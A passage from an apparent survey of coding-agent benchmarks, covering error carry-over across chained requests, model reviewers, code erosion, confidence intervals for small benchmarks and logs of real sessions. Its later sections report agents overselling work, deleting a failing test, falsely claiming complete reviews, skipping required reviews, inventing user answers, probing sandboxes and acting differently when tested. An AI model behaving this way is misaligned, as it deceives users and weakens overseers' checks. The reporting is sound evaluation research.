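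The drop from 95% to 51% is also weak evidence that mistakes carry forward, because twenty unrelated tasks could have produced much the same drop. An agent with an independent 95% chance of completing each request would complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), which is close to the 40% of attempts that contained no mistakes. Evidence that mistakes carry forward has to come from what happens after a mistake.

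### After an unnoticed mistake

Cuadron and Gupta first tested whether agents write code that is hard to build on. They had agents attempt the same request on the developers' code and on agent code that had passed every hidden test so far. Success was 1 point lower on the agent code on average, and 3.6 points lower for the worst-affected model. Agent code is therefore nearly as good a base as human code once someone has checked it, at least in projects where the agent eventually gets everything right.

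The researchers then let five models continue past a mistake as if nothing had happened. The models failed the next request 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 4% to 17% after a request that had passed. Some of this difference arises because the requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. For three of the models, the researchers removed that effect by running the same requests on the developers' code:

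| Model | Failures after an unnoticed mistake | Failures on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |

"Roughly double" is a fair summary of the three, but the effect ranges from 1.7 times to more than four times, and for Fable 5 it could be due to chance. Starting a new conversation on the faulty code didn't help, which suggests that the code causes the problem, not the earlier conversation. Most mistakes also stay in place, since only 27% of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in the first attempts ever passed again.

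One chain comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels that change what a function does. Two of them had to register a new command even when used alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol's code did this correctly. Request 9 asked for all three to work together on one function. The agent, now in a new conversation, saw that the decorators were only one commit old, concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve, and redesigned them. The new test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed and kept failing to the end of the chain.

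A benchmark that ran only the new test would have counted this as a success. It would also have counted 38.5% of the first failures in the chains as successes, because in those cases the agent fully met the new request and broke only something older.

The cleo case also shows how hard it is to grade a chain fairly. Request 9 didn't mention decorators used alone, and half of all attempts at it failed. When Cuadron and Gupta had language models examine all 4,787 failures from the first attempts, the models attributed 795 (17%) to the tests. Nobody has yet checked the requests by hand. In 96% of the failures, another model or another attempt passed the same request, so few of the requests are impossible. But an agent can pass an unfair test by guessing what the test's writer intended.

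### Why agents miss their own mistakes

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%). An agent that misreads a request will usually write tests that fit its misreading.

Some unnoticed mistakes came with visible warnings. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers examined 300 such mistakes. In at least 43 of them, a test that failed during grading had already appeared as a failure in the agent's own output.

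A second agent does little better as a reviewer. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 1,090 wrong solutions and 1,090 correct ones, and on average the models judged 53% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, though it rejected only 23% of the wrong solutions. The three GPT models rejected more of the wrong solutions, but also 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

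The 53% doesn't apply to ordinary agent work, most of which is correct. An agent had already checked and submitted the wrong solutions in this evaluation, so the obvious errors were gone. If some failed only because the tests were unfair, the reviewers were right to accept them.

Another test added a minimal outside check. After each failed request except the last, the agent received a message that verification had failed and got one chance to repair the work before the next request. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59% with this check, which always agreed with the grader.

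GLM-5.3 gained 22 points and GPT-5.6 Sol only 1. Repairs also increased the share of chains in which a model broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 points depending on the model. More specific messages were more effective. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its mistakes when the message named the failing tests, but only 17% when it didn't.

### How code changes as requirements grow

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents start from nothing and then extend their own code, whereas BOBA-Bench starts them with code that people designed. The benchmark, introduced in March, has 36 problems divided into 196 steps. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of code, automatic fixes, and three more languages. An agent that writes the first step for Python alone may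 have to rewrite much of its code in the second.

GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, passed all the tests at only 29 of the 196 steps, and no model completed a whole problem. At 26 other steps, GPT-5.5's new features worked but something from an earlier step didn't.

Orlanski and colleagues measure code quality separately from correctness, in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Each function gets a weight:

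weight = complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is the number of separate paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 25 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines each. The large function weighs 16 × 5 = 80 and the small ones 5 × 4 = 20 each, so erosion is 80/160, or 0.5.

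Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts at a problem, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding branches to one function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. Erosion averaged 0.68 in agent code and 0.34 in 473 human projects. It rose in 53% of the human projects' histories. The comparison is loose because an agent's step that adds a whole feature involves a different amount of work from the changes between two sampled commits in a human project.

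Correctness also fell. Agents passed the tests of basic functions on 64.6% of first steps but only 35.5% of last steps. Later steps may simply be harder, and the researchers didn't check this by running them on clean code. Tidier code also doesn't guarantee better results. Telling GPT-5.5 to avoid common kinds of bad code cut its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but it then passed 18 steps instead of 29.

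These results are consistent with the finding that checked agent code is a good base. The requests in BOBA-Bench are mostly modest additions to an existing design, and a program can become untidy long before small changes to it start to fail. The untidiness may cause problems only when a request forces a redesign, as many of the steps in SlopCodeBench do.

### Consistent and wrong

An agent can also repeat the same mistake whenever it attempts a task. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and counted the tasks on which a model submitted a patch every time and was wrong every time:

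| Model | Runs submitted | Runs correct | Tasks submitted and wrong in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

The 19 tasks that GPT-5 failed in all five runs account for 95 of its roughly 140 failed runs. The Princeton consistency formula would give the model a perfect consistency score on all 19, and choosing the most common answer from several runs wouldn't help. On one task, the correct fix was to remove an unwanted data conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning about it, and GPT-5 misread the task in the same way.

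Faulty tests like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified could produce the same pattern, and every model failed eight of Mehta's 50 tasks in every run. But all four models were graded with the same tests, so faulty tests can't easily explain why 33 tasks show this pattern for Llama 4 and 7 do for Claude. All four models are now old, and newer ones may repeat fewer mistakes.

Mehta also gave the models reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The right response was to change nothing, but every model edited the code anyway in at least 60% of its runs.

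### When the report contradicts the record

In Mehta's study, "submitted" means only that the agent returned a patch. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the agents' own records of what they did. The agents' task was to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. Across 61 reports, the records contradicted nine claims of completion but none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

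Nine in 61 is about 15%, but the sample was small, and language models labelled it before the researchers reviewed the labels. Poor work was much more common. Only three of the 50 agents built from scratch scored above 50 out of 100 on hidden cases, so most of the bad work came with a report that the records did not contradict. Eleven builders had reason to be confident because they scored at least 90 on the two example cases they could test, but they averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones.

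False reports were much more common in a study of code review. Tara Research Team (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread, and in 80.4% of those, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. About 55% of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

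A language model that checks an agent's work may also accept a false report of success. In tests on everyday tasks in personal apps, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that model judges treated confident closing messages as evidence of success.

### Would code review catch the mistakes?

Many developers review a change before they request the next one, so BOBA-Bench may overstate the problem for ordinary teams. Developers also normally add tests to the project with each feature, but the benchmark leaves out this protection by keeping its tests hidden throughout the chain.

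In a side experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left the tests for completed requests in the project. Success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Since these models had failed only 5% to 7% of those requests, the visible tests prevented most of the failures. Such tests show an agent when it has broken earlier work and which names and conventions later tests expect. A team that adds good tests with every change should therefore do better than the benchmark suggests. But the developers wrote these tests, and tests that an agent writes may reflect its own misunderstandings.

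The value of review also depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5% of requests, independently each time, and the team fixes every mistake that the reviewer finds. The chance of ending a chain of 20 requests with no mistakes left would be:

| Mistakes the reviewer catches | Chains with no mistakes left |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 23%, the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% |
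| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |

Occasional false alarms do little harm. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected one in ten correct submissions at random, completion fell by at most 2 points compared with a perfect checker. Rejecting half of the correct submissions removed most of the benefit of checking.

Human reviewers could do better than the 59% that BOBA-Bench reached with its bare message, because they can explain what is wrong or fix it themselves. They could also do worse, because they might overlook some failures, while the message flagged every failed request before the last one. Cuadron and Gupta tested only models as reviewers, so their study doesn't show how many of these mistakes people would catch.

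## What a result from a few tasks can support

BOBA-Bench ran every model eight times on each of 280 chains. Benchmarks of production work are often far smaller, partly because each task can take an expert a week to prepare. Real-SWE has ten tasks, with eight runs of each per agent. Those 80 runs are much weaker evidence of an agent's ability than single runs at 80 different tasks would be.

### Uncertainty over runs and over tasks

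Chance affects a benchmark score in two ways. An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, and the benchmark's builders might have picked ten other, equally suitable tasks that were easier or harder. Running the same tasks more times reduces only the first kind of uncertainty.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. According to Executive Gov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. A company choosing an agent for its own work needs to know the generalized accuracy, because its tasks won't be the ones in the benchmark.

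*PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) has 26 tasks that ask agents to design optical devices by writing code and running simulations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task three times and averaged 0.316 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the tasks held fixed, the 95% interval for that average was 0.305 to 0.326. Allowing for the choice of tasks as well widened it about eightfold, to 0.230 to 0.400.

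Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. For T tasks with n runs each, the variance of the average score is then

variance = B/T + W/(T × n),

where B is the variance of the success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, therefore advise evaluators with a fixed budget to use as many tasks as they can before repeating any. If B is five times W, spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks instead of ten cuts the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, by 68%.

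### The top two scores on Real-SWE

On Real-SWE, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of 80 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 27. If all 80 runs were independent, the usual 95% margin for Fable 5.1 would be

1.96 × √(0.3875 × 0.6125 / 80) = 0.107,

or about ±11 points. But if an agent misunderstands how the billing service stores its tax settings, it will probably fail that task on most of its eight runs. The later failures then add little to what the first one showed about its ability to handle company code.

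The within-task correlation measures how alike such runs are. It equals B/(B + W), the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. For the steady agent, which always solves the same half of the tasks, it is 1, and for the coin-toss agent it is 0. The standard correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (n − 1) × correlation.

With eight runs and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5. The margin grows by the square root of 4.5, to about ±23 points. The 80 runs are then worth about as much as single runs at 18 different tasks. Other ways of spending the runs would give these margins, for the same success rate and correlation:

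| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | ±30 points |
| 10 | 8 | 80 | ±23 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | ±21 points |
| 40 | 2 | 80 | ±13 points |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | ±11 points |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption chosen for illustration. Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, the general-assistant benchmark. Correlations in that range would put Fable 5.1's margin between ±19 and ±27 points. For coding, *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports eight runs of an agent built on a small Gemma 4 model on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved ten. Those counts imply a correlation of at least about 0.5, whatever its results on the other 35. The correlation could be different for a stronger agent on harder work.

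Specific Labs shows 95% confidence intervals with its scores but doesn't explain in the caption how it calculated them. It calls the eight runs of each task independent, which is true only in that each run starts afresh. The width of an interval is a rough clue to the method. About 11 points on each side of Fable 5.1's score would suggest that the calculation treated all 80 runs as unrelated, and about 20 or more would suggest that it allowed for the choice of tasks. Miller warns against treating runs as unrelated whenever a benchmark repeats its questions.

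Other published intervals need checking too. On Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, the "confidence intervals" are the lowest and highest scores across runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for intervals that cover only the variation between runs. Mustahsan and colleagues print a formula that pools all runs, but their results evidently don't use it. For GPT-4o on GAIA's 53 easiest questions, with 64 runs of each, the formula would give ±1.4 points, but their table gives ±8.7.

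### Too few tasks to measure their own spread

Even the corrected margin relies on a bell-curve approximation that works poorly for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 evaluations with known true scores and between 3 and 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If an agent fails every question, the usual interval also has zero width, as though the result were certain.

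Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval, a long-established alternative for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from a broad range of possible scores and narrows it using the results. If an agent tries ten tasks once each and fails them all, the usual interval runs from 0% to 0%, while Wilson's runs from 0% to 28%.

Wilson's interval is also too narrow when questions come in related groups, such as repeated runs of one task. Miller recommends a standard error that adjusts for such groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, this adjustment also failed with small samples, and only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals of the right width.

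Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used real results to show that uncertainty estimates can be unreliable when tasks come from only a few repositories. Qiu drew sets of 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks from a few repositories and estimated the uncertainty by resampling those repositories, since tasks from the same repository tend to be somewhat alike. With two repositories, the 95% intervals contained an agent's score on all 500 tasks only 53% of the time. With one repository, they never did, because a single repository gives no information about how much repositories differ.

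Qiu estimates the correlation from other agents' earlier results and then applies the standard correction. This raised coverage to 94–95%, and three earlier sets of results worked nearly as well as ten. The method works less well for pass@k. On a mathematics benchmark, intervals for pass@16 still contained the true score only 76% of the time in the most concentrated design.

An evaluator with only ten tasks and no earlier results would have to estimate the spread from those ten. The standard correction raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.26, which widens the margin from ±23 points to ±26. Tasks that share a codebase would add further correlation. This effect was modest in Qiu's data, where 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

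### Comparing agents task by task

Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 5 points, and both agents attempted the same ten tasks. An unusually hard selection would have lowered both scores, and subtracting one agent's result from the other's on each task removes much of that shared effect. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±32 points with a correlation of 0.5 between runs, and ±15 even if every run were independent.

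How much this helps depends on the results for each task. Two invented patterns both produce totals of 31 and 27:

| Fable 5.1's successes compared with Astra's | Lead and 95% margin |
|---|---|
| One more on each of four tasks, equal on six | 5 ± 5 points |
| Eight more on each of two tasks, six fewer on each of two others, equal on six | 5 ± 42 points |

The small advantage is fairly consistent in the first pattern, but in the second, replacing a single task could reverse the ranking. Even the first is weak evidence under the sign test, a stricter method that counts only which agent did better on each task. Four wins and no losses give a p-value of 0.125. An agent with no losses would need at least six wins to get below the usual 0.05.

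Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that repeated runs are more useful for comparing models than for scoring a single one. Models of similar strength tend to do badly on the same questions, so when Wang subtracted their results question by question, most of the remaining variation usually came from differences between runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming questions, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points before the gap is statistically significant. Subtracting results question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

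Ten tasks are still very few. Miller calculates that a benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, assuming no variation between runs and a moderate correlation between the two models. An arithmetic error inflates this figure, and the stated assumptions give about 730. Under the same assumptions plus ordinary variation between runs, ten tasks with eight runs each can reliably detect only differences of about 31 points or more.

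Nguyen's experiments show how easily a modest lead can disappear. Six configurations of a larger Gemma 4 agent solved between 37 and 44 of the same 70 tasks, but even with this 10-point spread, no two differed detectably. Nguyen also tried three changes to the smaller agent that produced gains of 1.0 to 6.2 points in their first trials, then tested each change once on new tasks. Two of the gains vanished (−0.35 and −0.39 points), and the third, at 4.1 points, fell short of the standard of proof set in advance. Some shrinkage was likely because Nguyen had selected these changes for their good first results, much as someone might pick the top agent from a leaderboard.

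### When no failure occurs

Small samples are especially misleading about rare failures. Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without deleting data it should have kept. If the true rate of such deletions is p, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly rule out rates that would make the record less than 5% likely, which leaves rates up to about 3/n (the "rule of three"). After 80 clean runs, a rate of up to about 3.7% remains plausible.

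If the true rate were 1.9% (source given below), 80 runs would all be clean about 22% of the time, since 0.981^80 is about 0.22. An evaluator would need 157 clean runs to bring that chance under 5%. At the same 5% threshold, ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The rule assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of the same ten tasks aren't independent. Suppose an agent always deletes something important on 5% of tasks and never on the rest. A random set of ten tasks would include none of those tasks about 60% of the time, and repeating the set would never reveal the problem. In this extreme case the sample size is ten rather than 80, so a deletion rate of up to 26% remains plausible.

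The runs must also give the agent an opportunity to fail. Pan and colleagues point out that turning a count of failures into a rate requires a record of exposure, such as hours of work or the number of tool calls. If only two of the ten tasks give the agent access to live data, it could have deleted that data in only 16 of the 80 clean runs.

By the same reasoning, an agent that solves one task in all eight runs could still have a success rate as low as 69% on that task.

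### The case for small benchmarks

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are faulty. Adding more tasks of the same quality to such a benchmark narrows the margin of error without correcting the distorted score. Someone who builds only ten tasks can have several engineers check each one. Bowyer and colleagues object to error bars that don't reflect how small a sample was, but not to small benchmarks themselves. They note that specialised work is expensive to turn into test questions, and cite a set of 510 annotated contracts that cost an estimated $2 million.

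People can also read the records of a small test, as they did at Databricks. Wang notes that an automatic pass or fail gives only one bit of information after a lot of work, and suggests that smaller, harder benchmarks will have to get more information from each question. Interviewers do this by looking at how a candidate reached an answer. If an agent's failures on the billing task all come from the same overlooked tax exemption, its developer knows what to fix, even though the overall score is uncertain by 20 points.

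A single run can show that something is possible. Wang gives the example of a model that solves an important open problem, where nobody would object to a sample of one. Similarly, one run in which an agent deletes the only copy of a live system's credentials proves that this can happen. Showing how often it happens requires evidence that meets the usual statistical standards.

Small samples can also establish large differences. With its ±23-point margin, Fable 5.1's score ranges from about 16% to 61%, well below the 90% or more that a company might want before leaving an agent unsupervised. The 22.5-point gap between first and last place on Real-SWE is less certain, because its margin is about ±28 points if the scores are treated as unrelated. A task-by-task comparison might well confirm the gap, but luck probably contributed to its size, since it is the widest of the 28 gaps between pairs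 of the eight agents.

### Claims that ten tasks can and cannot carry

All these margins assume that the tasks resemble a random sample of the work in question. Specific Labs looked for companies with many users, strong engineering teams and demanding workloads. Even a thousand tasks selected this way might not represent a small firm with untidy code and few tests. With that limit in mind, and provided that the verifiers are sound, Real-SWE supports some claims much better than others:

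| Claim | Support from ten tasks with eight runs each |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 can do some of this work | Strong, because it succeeded 31 times |
| Fable 5.1 isn't ready to do such work unsupervised | Strong, because even the top of its range is about 61% |
| A particular business rule confuses an agent | Good for that task, if someone reads the runs |
| Fable 5.1 would beat GPT-6 Astra again on these ten tasks | Weak, because variation between runs alone gives 5 ± 11 points |
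| Fable 5.1 is better than GPT-6 Astra at company code in general | Very weak, because the choice of tasks adds to that uncertainty |
| Fable 5.1 would complete about 39% of another company's tasks | Almost none, because the margin is wide and the work may differ |
| An agent with no serious accidents in 80 runs has them in under 1% of runs | None, because this would take about 300 independent clean runs |

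Specific Labs could settle the fourth claim by running the same ten tasks more times. If the true gap is 5 points and the correlation is 0.5, about 70 runs of every task by each agent would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Settling the fifth claim would require new tasks, roughly 390 under Miller's assumptions, with eight runs each.

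## Benchmark results and records of real use

Real-SWE's scores come from runs that an evaluator set up, and adding tasks would make the scores more precise without changing that. Logs of real sessions are the most direct evidence of what agents do for the people who use them.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers of these repositories had installed a tool that saves their conversations with the agents alongside the code. An earlier version of this collection supplied the 718 real requests that Kim and colleagues compared with benchmark instructions.

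The sessions differ from benchmark runs in purpose and user involvement as well as wording. Most coding benchmarks require a change to the code, but the most common specific purpose of a prompt in SWE-chat is to understand existing code (18.2%), ahead of writing new code (12.1%). In the Claude Code sessions, the agent typically works for about 20 seconds before the user's next turn, and users interrupt it or object to its work on about half of all prompts. The result therefore depends on the user's corrections as well as the agent's skill, and a benchmark in which the agent works alone measures only the agent's skill.

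Rates of behaviour don't carry over easily from benchmarks to real use either. In UnderSpecBench, where many requests were deliberately vague, Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 44.5% of its runs in Claude Code. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns. The figures are compatible because a turn is much shorter than a run and the models and requests differ, but nobody could have predicted the SWE-chat rate from the UnderSpecBench rate.

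### Misleading reports and weakened review

Transluce, a research organisation that makes a tool for examining agents' records, looked for two kinds of misbehaviour in 8,600 real sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from its own work. Zhang (2026) describes the results in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*.

An agent oversells when its messages make the work seem more complete or better tested than its own record supports. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it failed to convert. The other behaviour, which Transluce calls monitor evasion, is weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission, for example by skipping a required review. It counts even if the agent discloses it, and a general instruction such as "just get it done" doesn't count as permission.

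Claude Opus 5, a language model, judged the sessions against a written rubric for each behaviour. For overselling, it listed the agent's claims and compared them with the output the agent had seen. For weakened review, it looked for a check that applied to the work, then for an act that weakened the check, and then for the user's permission. It marked a case as severe only if there was strong evidence of serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live, or of flagrant conduct, and it did not count honest mistakes as severe.

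In one severe case, a broken planning tool that was supposed to ask the user questions returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each question and saved them all as the user's decisions. The damage was slight because the user noticed and the agent's file was easy to withdraw, but under the judge's instructions, wholesale invention counts as flagrant.

Claude Fable drafted the rubrics from a short description and example sessions, and the researchers revised them by hand. They then tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read cases the judge had called severe, and compared its verdicts with their own labels for a small set of sessions. After several rounds, they had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict and decide whether it should stand. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

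These checks mainly guard against false alarms. They give much weaker evidence about severe cases the judge missed, and *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* acknowledges that agents' omissions were especially hard to spot. The judge has to check the whole session to notice that an agent never started a required review.

The severe cases were concentrated in the public sessions:

| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
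|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 (about 86) | 0.1% of 3,627 (about 4) |
| Weakening review | 1.9% of 4,990 (about 95) | 0.0% of 3,671 (at most 1) |

The 1.9% is the rate used above to show how little 80 clean runs prove.

Some tests found misleading reports far more often than the 1.8% rate from real use. In the study where agents reviewed a set of files, about 55% of runs produced one. That study counted every misleading report on one kind of task, while the 1.8% covers only severe cases across all kinds of work, so the two rates can't show whether agents are more honest in real use than in tests.

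### Why the two collections differ

Chance can't explain the gap. At SWE-chat's rate, Transluce's own sessions would have contained about 70 severe cases of weakened review.

Almost half of the severe cases of weakened review in SWE-chat came from one user, possibly because that user's projects had detailed review rules for the agent to break. Without those cases, the rate of severe cases would be about 1%. Sessions from one user resemble repeated runs of one task, so the 4,990 sessions provide less information than the same number of independent sessions would.

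Many sessions have no required review, so they can't contain this behaviour. If Transluce's staff seldom required review, their rate would be low however the agents behaved. But this wouldn't explain the gap in overselling, because an agent can exaggerate in any session where it reports on its work. Differences in the tasks, the models or the users' instructions could affect both behaviours. Transluce's staff study agents for a living and may supervise them more closely than most people do, though the study doesn't test this.

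Comparisons between models have the same weakness, as Zhang warns, because users chose which model to give each task. Suppose two models each have a severe case in 1% of simple sessions and 5% of difficult ones. If 90% of the first model's sessions are simple but only 20% of the second's are, their overall rates will be 1.4% and 4.2%, and the second model's rate will be three times as high. A fair comparison would give both models the same tasks, as a benchmark does.

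### When an agent suspects a test

Benchmark results can overstate how carefully an agent behaves in real use if the agent recognises that it is being tested. Developers train models partly on graded tasks, so a model may learn to be more careful in settings that look graded than elsewhere.

Some precautions that keep a test valid may also make it easier for an agent to recognise that it is being tested. A container with no internet access and a project history that stops on the day of the bug report doesn't look much like a programmer's own computer.

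Sandboxed agents can sometimes work out where they are running and who is running them. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes how the institute ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent found out the institute's name, worked out who one of the human operators was, and pieced together when some of the institute's research had taken place. This does not show that such knowledge changes an agent's behaviour.

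Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In the incidents at Irregular, Claude models treated real websites as part of an exercise, and an agent that believes nothing is real has less reason to hold back. In Siren, the newest models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. If the models recognised the test, these rates could be either too high or too low. An evaluator could estimate the effect by running the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without.

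Zhang gives this problem as one reason to study real sessions, where there is no test for the agent to recognise. But researchers can't hold the conditions fixed in real sessions. In Siren, they could add written rules to a scenario and count how much less often agents left the sandbox. In SWE-chat, the user with the most severe cases of weakened review had unusually detailed rules. Those rules may have given the judge more violations to find, so the records alone can't show whether rules make agents behave worse.

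Researchers can recover some control by turning real sessions into tests. According to Baumann and colleagues, two newer benchmarks, SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT, do this with sessions from SWE-chat. Both simulate a user based on those sessions, so different agents can be tested on the same realistic request. The simulated user may not react as the real one would have, a weakness shared by the simulated colleagues in SWE-CoWork.

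### Research tasks at OpenAI

Records can also measure how often agents finish the work people give them. OpenAI publishes estimates for the tasks that its own researchers hand to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these rates of completion without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
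| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These tasks were real work in a company's private code, so they avoid two common objections to benchmarks, that the tasks are artificial and that the answers have been published. But they don't come with hidden tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, explains that an AI agent classified the outcomes and that the published rates excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI has since updated its method.

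Leaving out uncertain cases can make a success rate look more precise than it is. Suppose 100 tasks end in 40 clear successes, 47 clear failures and 13 outcomes that nobody can determine. Without the 13, the success rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 53%.

The 46% also excludes tasks that an agent finished with help, so the other 54% aren't all failures. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A rate that includes tasks finished with help would be more useful to a programmer who plans to supervise the agent and step in when needed.

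An overall success rate hides large differences between kinds of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The overall rate of 46% would be far too high an estimate for a team that mainly does the second kind of work.

These differences also make the trend harder to interpret, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 60% of its work and the rest is coding, its overall success rate will rise from 30% to 57% even though the agent hasn't improved. In the September report, OpenAI found a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring between January and August. The agents have probably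 improved as well, since newer models also do better on fixed benchmarks, but OpenAI's figures can't separate the two causes.

A completed task isn't necessarily good research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". It also reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction under human supervision, and Anthropic weights each task by how long it would take a person. Because the two companies use different measures, their figures can't show whose agents are better.

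### Failures that nobody notices

A log usually contains no independent check of whether the work was correct. If a user accepts a fix for invoices in yen and closes the session, the record looks like a success even if invoices in Korean won are still wrong. Baumann and colleagues found that users typically catch errors only when they inspect the agent's output. Transluce's judge sometimes had little evidence besides the user's reaction, and some users stopped early or took back their complaints.

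Researchers can find some hidden faults by testing the code afterwards. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the project before and after each commit. When agents had written more than 99% of the code that users kept, the scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. The difference may partly reflect the kinds of software people leave entirely to agents. The scanner also detects only certain kinds of fault, so it would miss a bug that puts the wrong total on an invoice.

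### Who and what the records leave out

The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their sessions, and Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. People who work on confidential code are unlikely to appear, and participants may leave out sessions they don't want to show.

Abandoned sessions may also be missing from the records. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. If 20% of all sessions were abandoned and unrecorded, and each deserved a zero, the average for all sessions would be 58.6.

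Even a complete record can go out of date quickly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of people using OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people outside software development. Over roughly the same period, the share of individual users who requested at least one task worth more than eight hours of human work rose nearly tenfold. A change in the failure rate between January and June could therefore come from the new users and harder requests rather than from the agents.

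### Dangerous access before any harm

A record of what agents did can't show everything they were able to do. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026), a position paper from Bluebear Security, examines the gap between an agent's mandate and its effective authority. The mandate is what the user authorised, and the effective authority is what the agent can cause with its tools and credentials.

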